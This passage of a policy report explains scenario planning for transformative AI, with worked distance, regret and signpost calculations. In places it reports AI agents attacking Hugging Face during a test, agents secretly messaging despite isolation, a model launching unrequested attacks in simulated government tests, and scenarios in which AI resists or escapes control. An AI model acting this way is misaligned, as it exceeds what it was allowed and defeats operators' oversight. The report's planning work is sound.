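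These matches are easy to exaggerate. Anyone who searches old scenarios today knows what to look for, and a set with ten endings offers many chances of a loose match. As Taleb warns, people find surprises predictable once they have happened. The events of 2026 also didn't affect the whole world, so they weren't wild cards in Petersen's sense, and they weren't black swans because people had discussed both escapes and pauses for years. They can show how well scenarios anticipated moderate surprises, but little about how well scenarios cover the extremes.

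Planners could have written a scenario in which an AI test leads to an attack on another company, but they would have had to think of that shock first. Outsiders had little chance of learning that this had already happened, because Anthropic ran the tests as early as April but didn't disclose the breaches until the end of July. Planners who want realistic shocks could ask staff at AI companies about near misses.

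Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A company in that position has to respond before anyone has confirmed who is responsible. Clean backups and staff with the authority to cut connections would help against any intruder, so preparing them would have needed less foresight than planning for an attack by AI agents.

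The July attack also affects the official's example of a preposterous future, in which AI systems from rival companies all stop work and demand legal rights. As The Voroscope advises, the official should recheck the assumption behind that judgement, which may have been that AI systems couldn't organise themselves without permission. METR found that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The official now needs a different reason to call a strike for legal rights preposterous, although it still looks very unlikely and the agents METR studied all belonged to one company.

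## What a scenario set for transformative AI needs to include

Planners want a scenario set small enough to use but varied enough to reveal where a plan would fail. Most judge variety by eye, but they can also measure it if every scenario is scored on the same drivers. The UK's 2026 scenarios include these scores.

### Distance and coverage

A simple way to measure how much two scenarios differ is to add up the steps between their scores on each driver. For scenarios a and b with n drivers, the distance is:

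d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

The Government Office for Science scores its scenarios from 1 to 5 on six factors. Slow Burn and Take-Off score 1 and 5 on capability, 3 and 2 on access, 4 and 1 on security, 1 and 4 on adoption, 1 and 5 on job displacement, and 3 and 1 on global cooperation. The differences add up to 17 out of a possible 24.

| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
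|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| **Open Frontier** | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Augmented Growth** | | | 10 | 14 |
| **Transformation Economy** | | | | 8 |

(These distances use the scores in the scenarios' headings. The office's descriptions of its charts sometimes differ. For example, they put cooperation in Augmented Growth at about 4, where the heading gives 5.)

A planner who can use only a few scenarios could choose the set whose two most similar scenarios differ as much as possible, which avoids near duplicates. Henrik Carlsen and colleagues have proposed similar ways to choose diverse scenarios, as have Steven Lord, Ariella Helfgott and Joost Vervoort.

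If a department wants three of the five UK scenarios, the most varied choice is Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, which are all at least 12 steps apart. This leaves out Slow Burn, even though Slow Burn and Take-Off are the two scenarios farthest apart. Any third scenario would be within 9 steps of one of them, so starting with the farthest pair can produce a less varied set.

A varied set of scenarios can still have poor coverage, meaning that it represents the other possible futures badly. To measure coverage, planners find the distance from every possible combination of scores to the nearest scenario in the set. The largest of these distances is the set's largest gap. For example, Open Frontier, in which criminal groups launch frequent automated attacks, is 12 steps from each of the three scenarios that the Department of Health and Social Care used, even though such a future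 would matter to hospitals too.

Counting every step equally can mislead. If Take-Off's security score rose from 1 to 5 and nothing else changed, the new scenario would be only 4 steps from the original, closer than any two scenarios in the UK set are to each other. Yet AI systems would do what their operators intended in one and secretly resist human control in the other. A security agency could count each security step three times, making the distance 12. Steps on the same scale may also differ in importance, since AI that overtakes experts could change society more than AI that improves slightly from a low level. Planners can try several weightings and check whether they still choose the same scenarios.

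### Searching for futures by computer

Planners can measure distances only between scenarios that someone has already described. The program in *Polyscene*, by Mustafa Abdelwahed and colleagues, looks for new ones. An analyst lists the actors, what each of them wants, the events that could happen and the conditions for each event. The analyst also picks the drivers that will distinguish one future from another, and limits how many events a story can contain. The program then finds the stories within that limit that meet four tests:

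- the story never breaks the analyst's rules about what can be true at the same time
- every actor has a reason for what it does, and the events are connected
- something the organisation cares about ends up different from how it started
- at least one driver ends in a state that the organisation did not expect

Many stories lead to the same final driver states, so the program keeps one story for each distinct outcome.

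The researchers tried this on possible wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair can end at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations (2^15). With a limit of five events, the program found eight outcomes, involving wars between five of the pairs. Three of those five pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not fought, and neither had Russia and the United States. The ten pairs that the program left at peace had not fought either.

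Five of the 15 pairs picked at random would have had only about a 2% chance of including all three wars. But a well-informed person in 2021 would not have picked at random, and the researchers already knew which wars had happened. They present the result as an illustration, not a test of the method.

In a second trial, on shipping, the program found that container ships might avoid the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023. It missed the production stoppages that followed at European factories in January 2024, because they required a longer chain of events than the program's limit allowed. When the Panama Canal ran short of water, Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. In the program's scenario, the ships sailed round South America instead, because the model didn't include a railway.

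AI planners would face the same limits. The researchers found wars much easier to model than shipping because a standard list of international events already existed. AI planners would probably have to write most of their own list, and their scenarios could include only events on that list. The limit of five events also favours sudden changes, such as a theft or a treaty, over gradual ones in which thousands of organisations each hand a few more decisions to AI. Because the program excludes the outcome the organisation expects, planners would have to add their own scenario in which current trends continue.

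The program also counts two futures as different even when they differ only by a single war. Four of its eight outcomes include a war between Iran and the United States. Planners could use a program like this to find the reachable futures, then use the distance between them to choose a few that differ more.

### Gaps in the UK's 2026 set

Every driver scores 1 in at least one of the five UK scenarios and 5 in at least one other. The set therefore covers the full range of each driver but leaves out some combinations of scores.

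Of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores, the one farthest from the UK set is 5, 5, 3, 1, 5 and 5, which is 12 steps from the nearest scenario. In this future, AI outperforms experts, anyone can use it and countries cooperate. Firms make little use of it, yet it replaces large numbers of workers. It is hard to see how both could be true, and the Government Office for Science notes that significant displacement would require higher adoption. A computer search for the largest gap can easily find inconsistent combinations like this one, so planners should remove them before searching.

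In all five UK scenarios, the displacement score is at most one point above the adoption score. If planners made this a rule, the largest gap would be 11 steps. One of the combinations at that distance scores 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. It describes a coherent future that no UK scenario resembles, in which a few companies have AI that outperforms experts but often evades control, and countries have agreed on standards that keep it out of most work.

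The most serious omission from the UK set is a future in which very fast progress stays under control or countries coordinate it. Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts, and it combines this with failed security and no cooperation. A scenario that scored 5 for both security and cooperation but matched Take-Off on the other four drivers would be 8 steps from Take-Off and only 6 from Augmented Growth, so someone looking for the largest gap would pass over it. Almost any policy that slows AI down will look good against the UK set, because the only future with very fast progress could end in disaster. A minister could not use the set to work out what Britain would lose by holding back, or how to share the gains if fast progress went well.

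Planners can find this kind of gap more reliably by checking pairs of extremes. Six drivers make 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of high and low, or 60 in total. If 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, the UK set includes 34 of the 60. It has no scenario that combines high capability with either strong security or strong cooperation. Like the 2023 set, it also has none that combines wide access with strong security. Some of the 26 missing combinations are unlikely, so a set doesn't need every combination, but six well-chosen scenarios could in principle include all 60.

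The office acknowledges several limitations:

- the drivers don't focus on social effects such as loneliness, inequality and job satisfaction, although the narratives mention some of them
- each narrative concentrates on that future's most pressing issues, so a problem described in one scenario may belong in others too
- shortages of energy, data and computing power could restrict the use of AI in many futures
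- more positive futures are possible with the right intervention

The scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, which partly explains the missing futures. But other governments and AI companies could also make fast progress go well, and the office's rules allow scenarios in which they do.

### What the set should contain

#### Slow progress and continued trends

A scenario set needs a slow scenario, even if planners worry mainly about dangerous AI, because some preparations for rapid progress do harm if progress slows. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, and say that preparing for difficult futures often produces tools that also work in easier ones. A hospital's backup systems, for example, help with almost any failure. But if an education ministry closes its accountancy courses because it expects AI to replace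 accountants, and progress then slows, the country will be short of accountants, and its preparations for superhuman AI won't help. Planners can use a slow scenario to find mistakes like this. The Government Office for Science also thinks a slowdown could leave institutions more likely to be surprised by a sudden breakthrough.

The set also needs a scenario in which current trends continue. Without one, each participant will still have a baseline in mind, and those baselines may differ. Writing one down lets people disagree about it openly. However, readers may treat this scenario as the forecast and ignore the rest. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring plans on comfortable futures that seem probable.

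#### Several kinds of fast progress

Sarma and colleagues want agencies to include scenarios in which AI advances very quickly. They note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years of early 2026.

Fast AI progress could turn out very differently depending on whether people keep control of AI, how many people hold power over it and whether countries cooperate. A single fast scenario can't separate these effects. If a plan fails in Take-Off, an official can't easily tell whether the cause was AI that resisted control or an American partnership that controlled access to the technology. Adding a scenario with reliable AI and very few owners would help, because if the plan also failed there, better safety research would not be enough to fix it.

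Planners have reason to include more scenarios of fast progress than of slow progress, because the best and worst outcomes of fast progress are further apart. But a set with three or four fast scenarios may lead readers to think fast progress is likely. Planners can reduce this risk by stating prominently that the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is.

#### Gradual loss of human influence

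In some futures, AI does what its operators ask and people still lose their influence over what happens. The UK set touches on this in Transformation Economy, where people give final approval to important strategic decisions but overrule AI less and less often. Looking ahead to 2040, the office expects people to become increasingly disempowered as they delegate more key decisions, even if the systems remain secure. Yet the scenario scores 4 out of 5 for security, because that scale measures whether AI obeys its operators and resists misuse. None of the six scales measures whether people still make the decisions, so anyone comparing the scores would miss the problem.

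People have always delegated decisions, as governments do to experts and pilots do to autopilots, so it is hard to say when delegation becomes a loss of influence. A practical test is whether people could go back to making the decisions themselves. A benefits office could ask whether its staff could still judge claims if it switched off its AI for a month, and whether anyone could explain the rules the AI had been applying. If the answer to both is no, the office has lost influence even if every claimant is satisfied.

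#### A coordinated slowdown

A scenario set needs to include a slowdown that governments agree on and maintain for years, because many plans assume that better AI models will keep arriving. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, but a long slowdown agreed by governments would raise different problems. Companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might go bankrupt. Countries would need to detect cheating and decide when to lift the limits.

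A slowdown is a policy for the American and Chinese governments, but it is a scenario for a Portuguese pension fund with large investments in chipmakers, which could only react to one. British officials are somewhere in between, because Britain could encourage an agreement to slow down but couldn't impose one.

#### A preferred future and a dismissed one

Officials can't see what a cautious plan would give up if every scenario describes a danger. They should therefore include at least one future that somebody wants, and name who wants it. The Government Office for Science encourages users to ask whether people in other parts of the world would prefer a different future. Officials may mistake a preferred future for a likely one, so they should scrutinize it as closely as the others and explain what would have to go right for it to happen.

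The set should also contain at least one future that the planners' colleagues dismiss. Planners can find one by reversing an assumption that all their other scenarios share. For example, the UK scenarios assume that people will widely use very capable AI. Reversing that assumption gives a future in which extremely capable AI exists but hardly anyone is allowed to use it, perhaps because scientists have found strong evidence that it can suffer.

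Such a future may be easier to prepare for than it sounds. AI does little important work in either this future or Slow Burn, so the two could have the same scores on every driver except capability. An employment ministry that had prepared for Slow Burn would already have much of what it needed.

#### Shocks

The Government Office for Science divides shocks into three types. First, a policy that everyone expects to work may fail, for example if nobody can check a general-purpose system in all its uses. Second, a trend may stop, for example if rivals no longer catch up with a company that takes the lead. Third, something unexpected may happen. The office's example is universal support for safety standards, which could arrive suddenly but would affect most drivers for years, so it deserves a full scenario.

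Shocks also add to the workload. Applying four shocks to each of eight scenarios would produce 32 cases. A team could keep the number at eight by drawing one shock at random for each scenario.

### A worked set of eight scenarios

The table below gives one set of scenarios that meets these requirements. The scenarios describe the world at the end of 2030, and the scores follow the order of the UK's six drivers. The classes are the judgements of an imaginary British official in October 2026.

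| Scenario | Scores | What happens | Class on the cone | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and Common | 1, 5, 2, 4, 4, 2 | Progress slows. Open-weight models spread everywhere, firms replace staff with mediocre AI, and criminals use it for frequent attacks | Plausible | Whether the plan depends on AI becoming reliable, or assumes that slow progress is safe |
| On Trend | 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. A few companies lead, and most workers use AI without losing their jobs | Projected | Whether the plan works if nothing surprising happens |
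| Loyal to the Few | 5, 1, 5, 5, 4, 1 | AI outperforms experts and obeys the two companies that own it. Everyone else depends on them | Possible, because nobody yet knows how to make such AI reliably obedient | Whether safe AI is enough without limits on its owners |
| Runaway Race | 5, 2, 1, 4, 5, 1 | AI outperforms experts and secretly resists control, while rival countries race ahead | Plausible | Whether the plan works when safety checks can't be trusted |
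| Slow Handover | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 2 | AI does what its operators ask. They ask it to decide more and more, until few people could take the decisions back | Plausible | Whether people could still reverse what AI decides |
| Treaty Brake | 3, 1, 3, 1, 1, 5 | After a serious accident, the United States, China and others limit AI development and keep AI out of most important work | Plausible | Whether the plan depends on better models arriving on time |
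| Shared Gains | 5, 4, 5, 4, 2, 5 | AI outperforms experts, many countries have access to it, and inspectors can check that everyone follows the safety rules | Possible, and preferable to the officials who wrote it | What a cautious plan would give up |
| Protected Minds | 5, 3, 4, 1, 1, 3 | Scientists find strong evidence that the best AI systems can suffer, and new laws forbid most uses of them | Preposterous | Whether the plan assumes that people will use whatever AI can do |

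Runaway Race has the same scores as Take-Off. The two closest scenarios in this set are 7 steps apart, compared with 8 in the UK set, even though this set has eight scenarios and the UK set has five. This set includes 48 of the 60 combinations of extremes, compared with 34 in the UK set. The future in which countries agree to keep dangerous AI out of most work is 11 steps from the nearest UK scenario but only 4 from Treaty Brake.

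This set has weaknesses too. None of the eight scenarios shows people losing control of AI despite strong international cooperation, so a team negotiating a treaty should add one that does. A defence ministry would need a scenario with a war between the United States and China, which the set also lacks. The only slow scenario is turbulent, and a finance ministry worried about a fall in the AI market might replace it with Slow Burn.

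The classes in the table are one official's judgements, so planners could ask each user to fill in that column before seeing anyone else's answers. A scenario that people place in very different classes is a good one to discuss first.

### How many scenarios planners can use

*Polyscene* reports that workshops usually produce three to five scenarios, and describes this as a shortcoming because some futures never get explored. A larger set covers more but takes longer to use. A department that tested 12 policies in eight scenarios, spending half an hour on each combination, would need 48 hours of discussion, compared with 24 hours for four scenarios. People facing 96 discussions may also start to rush, giving the last scenario the least thought.

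A department could keep all eight scenarios as a library and use four for each decision. If it chose only for variety, it would take Cheap and Common, Treaty Brake and Shared Gains, with either Loyal to the Few or Runaway Race as the fourth. Either way, the closest two scenarios are 10 steps apart. But neither set includes On Trend, because a continued-trend scenario has middling scores, which put it fairly close to all the others.

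Most departments would want On Trend anyway, since ministers will ask about it. The most varied group of four that includes it has On Trend in place of Treaty Brake, and its two closest scenarios are 9 steps apart. This group is only slightly less varied, but the department would no longer consider a slowdown, which matters if it is about to sign a long contract for future AI models.

The choice of the fourth scenario depends on the department's work. A competition regulator would learn more from Loyal to the Few, and a security agency from Runaway Race. Once the department has a policy it likes, it can spend a few minutes on each of the four scenarios it didn't choose, checking whether the policy would fail badly there. If it would, that scenario deserves a full discussion before the department adopts the policy.

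## Testing strategies against the scenarios

To make a decision using a set of scenarios, someone has to compare how plans perform across them. The simplest method is a stress test, in which officials test one plan against every scenario and note where it fails. More formal methods compare several plans at once and quantify their failures.

### Stress tests in government

GO-Science wants British departments to stress-test their plans against its 2026 scenarios. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), officials should ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario and what would become easier or harder. They should then look for changes that would help in several scenarios, and separate those they can make now from those that depend on other people. They should also check whether their plan makes some scenarios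 more likely.

Suppose a benefits agency plans to replace its caseworkers with an AI system on a ten-year contract. The table shows how the plan would fare in each of the five scenarios.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The system still needs human help, but the caseworkers have gone | Keep some caseworkers |
| Open Frontier | Criminals use AI to submit thousands of false claims | Keep some caseworkers |
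| Augmented Growth | Better systems appear every year, and the agency can't switch | A right to leave the contract |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies own the leading systems and raise their prices | A right to leave the contract |
| Take-Off | The system may have goals of its own, and nobody can check its decisions | Both changes, and safety rules for developers |

This year, the agency can keep some caseworkers and negotiate a way out of the contract. Each change helps in three of the five scenarios. Safety rules for developers would require other governments to act.

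Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, hopes the scenarios will give departments a shared baseline. The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted three of them, but Global Government Forum reports only recommended uses, with no example of a department changing a plan. Almost every plan fails a stress test in at least one scenario, so officials still need a way to choose between plans that fail in different scenarios.

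### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues proposed a method called robust decision making for finding strategies that hold up across many futures. Analysts begin by listing four things, which they label XLRM:

- uncertainties (X), which the decision maker can't control, such as how fast AI improves
- levers (L), the actions the decision maker could take now
- relationships (R), the ways in which actions and uncertainties could lead to outcomes
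- measures (M), the standards that different groups would use to judge those outcomes

A computer then combines each strategy with many futures and displays the results as a map. People study the map and suggest a strategy that might work well across those futures. The computer searches for futures in which that strategy does badly, people revise it, and the cycle repeats. Lempert and colleagues divide the work this way because people are good at spotting patterns and inventing solutions but also overlook inconvenient facts and convince themselves of false arguments.

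They tried the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for groups that hold different views. They tested fixed strategies ranging from staying the course to a crash effort to protect the environment, and found that none was robust. They had more success with strategies that change as evidence arrives. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a climate policy that ensures countries cut emissions but has a "safety valve" to stop the cuts from becoming too expensive.

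AI planners would have the most trouble with the relationships, because models of AI's effects on society are poorly tested. A team with a few written scenarios can instead estimate the outcomes itself and compare strategies in a small table.

### A worked regret table

An option's regret in a scenario is how much more it loses than the best option for that scenario. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

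Suppose an employment ministry is preparing for job losses caused by AI. It could do nothing, expand retraining gradually, or build reserve capacity, meaning enough trained staff and money to support millions of unemployed people at short notice. The invented figures below show the total loss in billions of pounds, including the cost of preparing, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
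|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 (0) | 40 (30) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Gradual preparation | 10 (10) | 10 (0) | 80 (40) | 40 |
| Reserve capacity | 20 (20) | 20 (10) | 40 (0) | 20 |

For example, gradual preparation loses £80 billion in a take-off and reserve capacity loses £40 billion, so the regret for gradual preparation is £40 billion. Minimax regret favours reserve capacity because its largest regret is the lowest of the three. If the ministry omits take-off from the table, the largest regrets become £30 billion, £10 billion and £20 billion, and the rule favours gradual preparation.

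A ministry willing to use probabilities could compare expected losses instead. Let p be the chance of take-off, with the other two scenarios equally likely:

- no preparation: 20 + 80p
- gradual preparation: 10 + 70p
- reserve capacity: 20 + 20p

Gradual preparation and reserve capacity have the same expected loss when p, the probability of take-off, is 20%. Above that, reserve capacity is better. The threshold doesn't depend on how the ministry divides the remaining probability between slow and continued progress, because each of these two options loses the same amount in both scenarios. Doing nothing can still be the best choice if slow progress is likely enough, which means more than 75% likely when take-off has no chance of happening. Officials who distrust precise probabilities may still be able to agree on whether the probability of take-off is above or below 20%.

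#### Adding an option or a scenario

Adding a bad option can change the result even if nobody would choose it. Suppose an adviser suggests cutting existing support for the unemployed, which would save £35 billion under slow progress but lose £60 billion under continued progress and £150 billion in a take-off. Its largest regret is £110 billion, far worse than any other option's. But its saving under slow progress raises every other option's regret there by £35 billion. The largest regret is now £45 billion for gradual preparation and £55 billion for reserve capacity, so the rule switches to gradual preparation even though neither option has changed. Expected loss doesn't have this fault, because adding the cuts doesn't change the other three options' figures.

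Minimax regret also ignores how likely each scenario is. Reserve capacity would still rank first in the original table even if take-off had a one-in-a-million chance. Anyone who wants the ministry to spend more on preparation could therefore change the ranking in their favour by adding a severe enough scenario.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a frightening scenario affects the choice only if some options do better in it than others. If AI kills everyone whatever the ministry does, every option has the same loss, so none has any regret. Before it calculates anything, the ministry can also remove options that nobody would seriously consider, though people may disagree about which those are.

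A better safeguard is to repeat the calculation with each scenario left out in turn. Reserve capacity remains the best choice when slow progress or continued progress is left out, but not when take-off is, so officials know to focus their debate on take-off. The check also shows the danger of leaving out slow scenarios, as the Department of Health and Social Care did. Without slow progress, the largest regret of reserve capacity falls from 20 to 10, which makes an expensive precaution look safer than it is.

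The ministry should test the estimated losses in the same way. If reserve capacity worked less well than the ministry hoped, so that a take-off cost more than £60 billion even with it, minimax regret would favour gradual preparation. The ministry might therefore learn more from a trial of the emergency payment system than from another argument about probabilities. Lempert and colleagues use regret mainly in this way, to find the futures in which a promising strategy does badly and to ask whether another would do better in them.

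### When other people react

The regret table assumes that nobody else responds to the ministry's choice. That assumption is reasonable for retraining but not for strategies that depend on rival governments or AI companies, so some planners test those strategies in games.

#### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from running 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually the United States, China and a technology company from each. Each turn covers two years, and every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what AI research to fund. Teams can keep some of these choices secret. The facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice, and the game builds towards AI that could change society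 as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Companies raced each other in almost every game in which research was public. Teams often stole AI secrets through cyberattacks, and a team that had fallen behind sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one team usually broke the agreement. Rushed agreements near the end of a game mostly failed. The best outcomes came after teams had spent years building trust and had agreed to a treaty with strong checks.

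In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay using it. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew a lot about AI risk. Some teams paused development earlier, which often prevented a catastrophe. A strategy that relies on companies to stop at the last moment therefore did badly in these games, while earlier limits did better.

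The players' choices are stronger evidence than the outcomes, which depended partly on the rules and the facilitators' rulings. For example, governments usually fell behind the companies, but the designers had built the game to produce this result unless governments acted early. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Unlike real executives, who would risk their companies and their lives, players risked nothing by using an unsafe system. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some training, though of much weaker AI than the final systems in the game.

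#### The Canadian workshop

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

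Participants received the scenarios in advance. The scenarios vary in how quickly AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and whether the frontier has many developers, two or one (three). That makes 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five. Three of these involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
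|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Criminals misuse widely available AI | Promote AI use and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Economic upheaval and a gradual loss of human influence | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | War between rivals that each control a superintelligence | Cooperate internationally to avoid conflict |
| Hyperpower | Tyranny by whoever controls the only superintelligence | Cooperate to make it serve humanity |
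| Rogue ASI | A superintelligence escapes control and threatens everyone | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including superintelligence within five years. The choice of scenarios strongly influenced this conclusion, because the organisers deliberately favoured extreme ones that they thought governments neglected. They included no scenario in which people lose control of AI less capable than superintelligence. That omission looks more serious since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

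Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend some form of international cooperation in all five scenarios, which makes it a good candidate for a robust strategy. But they propose responses for each scenario rather than testing one plan in all five. Promoting AI use suits AI Stall, for example, but in Precarious Precipice it could speed up the loss of human influence. They recognise this tension and suggest that countries agree on limits, because a country that held back alone would fall behind.

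They also argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. That is a good argument for having a plan, but not for every expensive one. In the invented table, if the chance of take-off is 5%, the expected loss is £13.5 billion for gradual preparation and £21 billion for reserve capacity.

### Plans that change

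A ministry can write an adaptive plan instead of committing to one option for ten years. The plan combines actions to take now with later actions that depend on signposts, which are observable events or measures that show which scenario the world is moving towards. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a well-known version in 2013 for water management in the Netherlands. In their version, planners work out the conditions under which each policy would stop meeting its goals, then map the other policies they could switch to before that happens.

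Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend separating investments that make sense whenever transformative AI arrives, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems, from policies that make sense only if it arrives early or late. They recommend that officials state which assumption each of these policies depends on and decide when to check it again.

Suppose the employment ministry begins with gradual preparation and spends an extra £2 billion on monitoring, emergency laws and detailed designs for the reserve. It then builds the full reserve only if the signposts indicate a take-off. This plan loses £12 billion under slow or continued progress, and £50 billion in a take-off if the warning comes in time. Its largest regret is then £12 billion, compared with £20 billion for reserve capacity. If the warning comes too late, the plan loses £82 billion and its regret rises to £42 billion.

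The adaptive plan saves £8 billion under slow or continued progress compared with building the reserve at once. If the warning always came in time, the adaptive plan would have the lower expected loss as long as take-off was less than about 44% likely. If the warning came in time in only half of cases, that limit would fall to about 24%.

Warnings also have to come early enough. Suppose the reserve takes two years to build, and the ministry wants it ready when AI can complete software projects that take a person a month, or about 160 hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years, so the ministry should start building when AI can handle 2.5-hour tasks. If it doubles every seven months, the ministry should start at about 15 hours. METR's figure of at least 16 hours already exceeds both thresholds. The ministry would have more time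 if employers took years to use what AI can do, but it shouldn't count on that delay.

Legislation can be slower still. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, as the Centre for Future Generations notes in *The closing window for AI governance*. Even the jobs policies that Sarma and colleagues would leave until later depend on governments already having systems to pay benefits and retrain people.

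### Six signposts for AI

The signposts below cover different parts of the scenarios, and all of them have faults. The readings are the latest available as of early October 2026.

The best-known measure of AI's ability to work alone is the length of software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's May estimate of at least 16 hours is at the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure, so planners can no longer use this signpost to track further progress.

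AI's share of AI research could give early warning of a take-off. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI's agents look less independent, since more than half of their successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026).

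To monitor dangerous capabilities, planners can follow the results of hacking tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). However, OpenAI sets its own danger levels, and a simulation can't show how well real defences would work.

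Investment shows whether companies expect progress to continue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Some of that money is not for AI, and Sarma and colleagues warn that investors can be wrong. Computing power is necessary for better AI but doesn't guarantee it.

An employment ministry cares most about the effects on firms and jobs. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Company surveys rely on what managers choose to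 report, and employment figures arrive late and can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Relations between the United States and China affect whether a slowdown is possible. In September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Talks are a weak signpost because they commit neither country to anything. Inspections would be much stronger evidence of cooperation.

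Several of these readings come from companies with a stake in the result. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced its score. Companies could also have reason to report low figures if high ones would bring new regulation. Planners should give more weight to readings that an outside body has checked.

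### When to rebuild the set

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed many milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Officials can still commit in advance to reviewing their scenarios, because a review wastes little effort if the alarm is false.

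A planning team could check the signposts against the thresholds below every three months. The first two thresholds are adapted from triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest, and the rest are illustrative.

| Signpost | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Length of tasks | AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own |
| Share of AI research | An outside body confirms that AI has automated more than half of a leading company's AI research |
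| Dangerous capabilities | An attack by or with AI closes a major public service for a week |
| Investment | The four companies' planned spending doubles or falls by a quarter within a year |
| Firms and jobs | Unemployment rises for six months in the jobs most exposed to AI but not in others |
| United States and China | They sign a binding agreement on AI, or break off talks |

If one signpost passes its threshold, the team meets to decide whether any scenario needs changing. If two pass, the team rebuilds the whole set, because two separate measures are less likely to both be wrong. It also rebuilds the set if something happens that no scenario allows for and that would change a decision. Under this rule, a security agency whose scenarios covered only AI systems already in use would have had to rebuild its set after the attack on Hugging Face, because that attack came from a developer's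 own test.

When the danger is urgent, such as a new model that can help people make biological weapons, a security agency should act without waiting for a second signpost and revise its scenarios later. After rebuilding the scenarios for any reason, the team should repeat its stress tests and regret calculations, since adding or removing one scenario can change which plan looks best.

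## Evidence on whether scenario planning improves judgement

Building a scenario set, testing plans against it and starting again after every surprise takes a lot of officials' time, so a department could reasonably ask for evidence that this will improve their judgement. Companies adopted scenario planning long before there was much evidence for it. In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts’ judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) note that 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it in 1981. The researchers searched for experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students.

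Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, similarly found that most publications explain how to do scenario planning and claim that it works, but rarely give robust evidence. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 ways to create scenarios and say that researchers have tested few of them.

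### Do scenarios make people less sure?

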